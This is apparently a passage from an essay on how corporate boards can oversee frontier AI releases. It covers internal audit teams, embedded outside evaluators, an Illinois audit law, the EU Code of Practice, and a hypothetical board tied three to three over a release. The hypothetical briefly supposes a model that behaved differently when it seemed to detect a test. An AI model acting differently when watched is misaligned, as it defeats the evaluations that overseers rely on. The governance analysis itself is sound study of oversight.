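An internal audit team is one way to get information to directors. Its members check whether the company follows its own procedures, and they report to the board rather than to the executives they check. Schuett and colleagues argue that part-time directors need such an independent ally. Internal auditors can notice a skipped test within days. But they may worry about their careers, so the board, not the chief executive, should decide their leader's pay and dismissal. Auditors also need to understand AI well enough to see when a test is poorly designed.

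Outside evaluators depend less on the company for their careers, and some now work inside the labs. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to the evaluators' reports but can't block publication. In November OpenAI described its arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has an agreed area of work and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

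Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation, METR, broad access, so it may notice problems nobody asked it to look for. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more kinds of expertise, but a problem could fall outside everyone's agreed area. Both companies offered this access voluntarily. Timing matters most for directors because, although a report published after a launch can embarrass the company, the board can delay a model only if the evaluators brief it beforehand.

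An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require large AI developers to have independent audits every year, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could show directors that staff had been skipping tests for months, but it will often come too late for a decision about a particular model, since a lab may release several between audits.

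The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) focuses more on who is responsible inside the company. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they should assign a board committee or another suitable independent body to oversee severe risks, name the people who manage those risks, provide enough staff and money, and arrange internal or external checks. This makes it harder for directors to deny responsibility for safety, but the code does not require a board vote before each release.

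These measures work best together. An internal auditor might find that a test never took place, and an embedded evaluator might find that a completed test missed the real danger. Annual audits could then show whether the directors had acted on earlier warnings.

### A board split three to three

Suppose a lab has built a model that could earn billions of dollars a year, and its executives want to release it on Monday. The safety staff want eight more weeks to investigate why the model behaved differently when it seemed to detect a test. The board's six directors are evenly split between release and delay, and none of them will change their mind.

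Under Delaware's usual rules, a tied motion fails. If executives can release a model unless the board stops them, the cautious directors have to propose a delay, and a tie lets the release go ahead. If every release needs the board's approval, the executives' supporters have to propose it, and a tie blocks it. Anthropic's charter before its listing instead let the chief executive break a tie, as loops found.

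Except in the second row, the table assumes that executives can release the model unless somebody stops them.

| Design | Who decides | What happens on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board | The executives | Release |
| Ordinary board that must approve releases | The three cautious directors | Delay |
| Board where the chief executive breaks ties | The chief executive | Release |
| Separate nonprofit board | A majority of the nonprofit's directors, if they act in time | Release, unless they replace a company director first |
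| Nonprofit board with the same six members | The executives, because the nonprofit ties too | Release |
| Safety committee with a veto | A majority of the committee | Delay, if a majority objects |
| Fan and Nguyen's committee | The executives, after the full board ties over the committee's advice | Release, unless existing compliance rules forbid it |
| Seventh director elected by employees | The employees' director | Depends on that director |
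| Seventh director appointed by the government | The government's director | Depends on that director |
| Advisory ethics board | The executives | Release, perhaps after a public protest |
| Ethics board with a binding veto | A majority of the ethics board | Delay, if a majority objects |

The nonprofit could break the deadlock by replacing one of the directors who favour release with someone cautious, which would make the vote four to two for delay. It would have to agree on the change, find a candidate and call a board meeting before Monday. It would not need to take these steps if it could halt the release directly.

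A safety committee moves the dispute to the choice of its members. If three of the six directors sit on it and two of them want a delay, those two can stop the release. Had the board chosen one member differently months earlier, the committee might have allowed it. A committee with an even number of members can also tie, and the result would then depend on whether the release needed its consent.

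The employees' director would have a difficult choice, because the safety staff are only some of the voters. Engineers who had spent a year on the model might want it released, and many of their colleagues would be thinking about their shares. Under a German-style rule with equal numbers on each side, a chair who favoured release could use the tie-breaking vote to defeat the motion to delay.

The example also assumes that the directors have heard the safety staff's objection. If the chief executive had described the test results as minor, the three cautious directors might have had no reason to propose a delay, and the safety committee might have had no reason to use its veto. An auditor or evaluator who could speak to the directors without the chief executive's permission would give them a chance to act before Monday.
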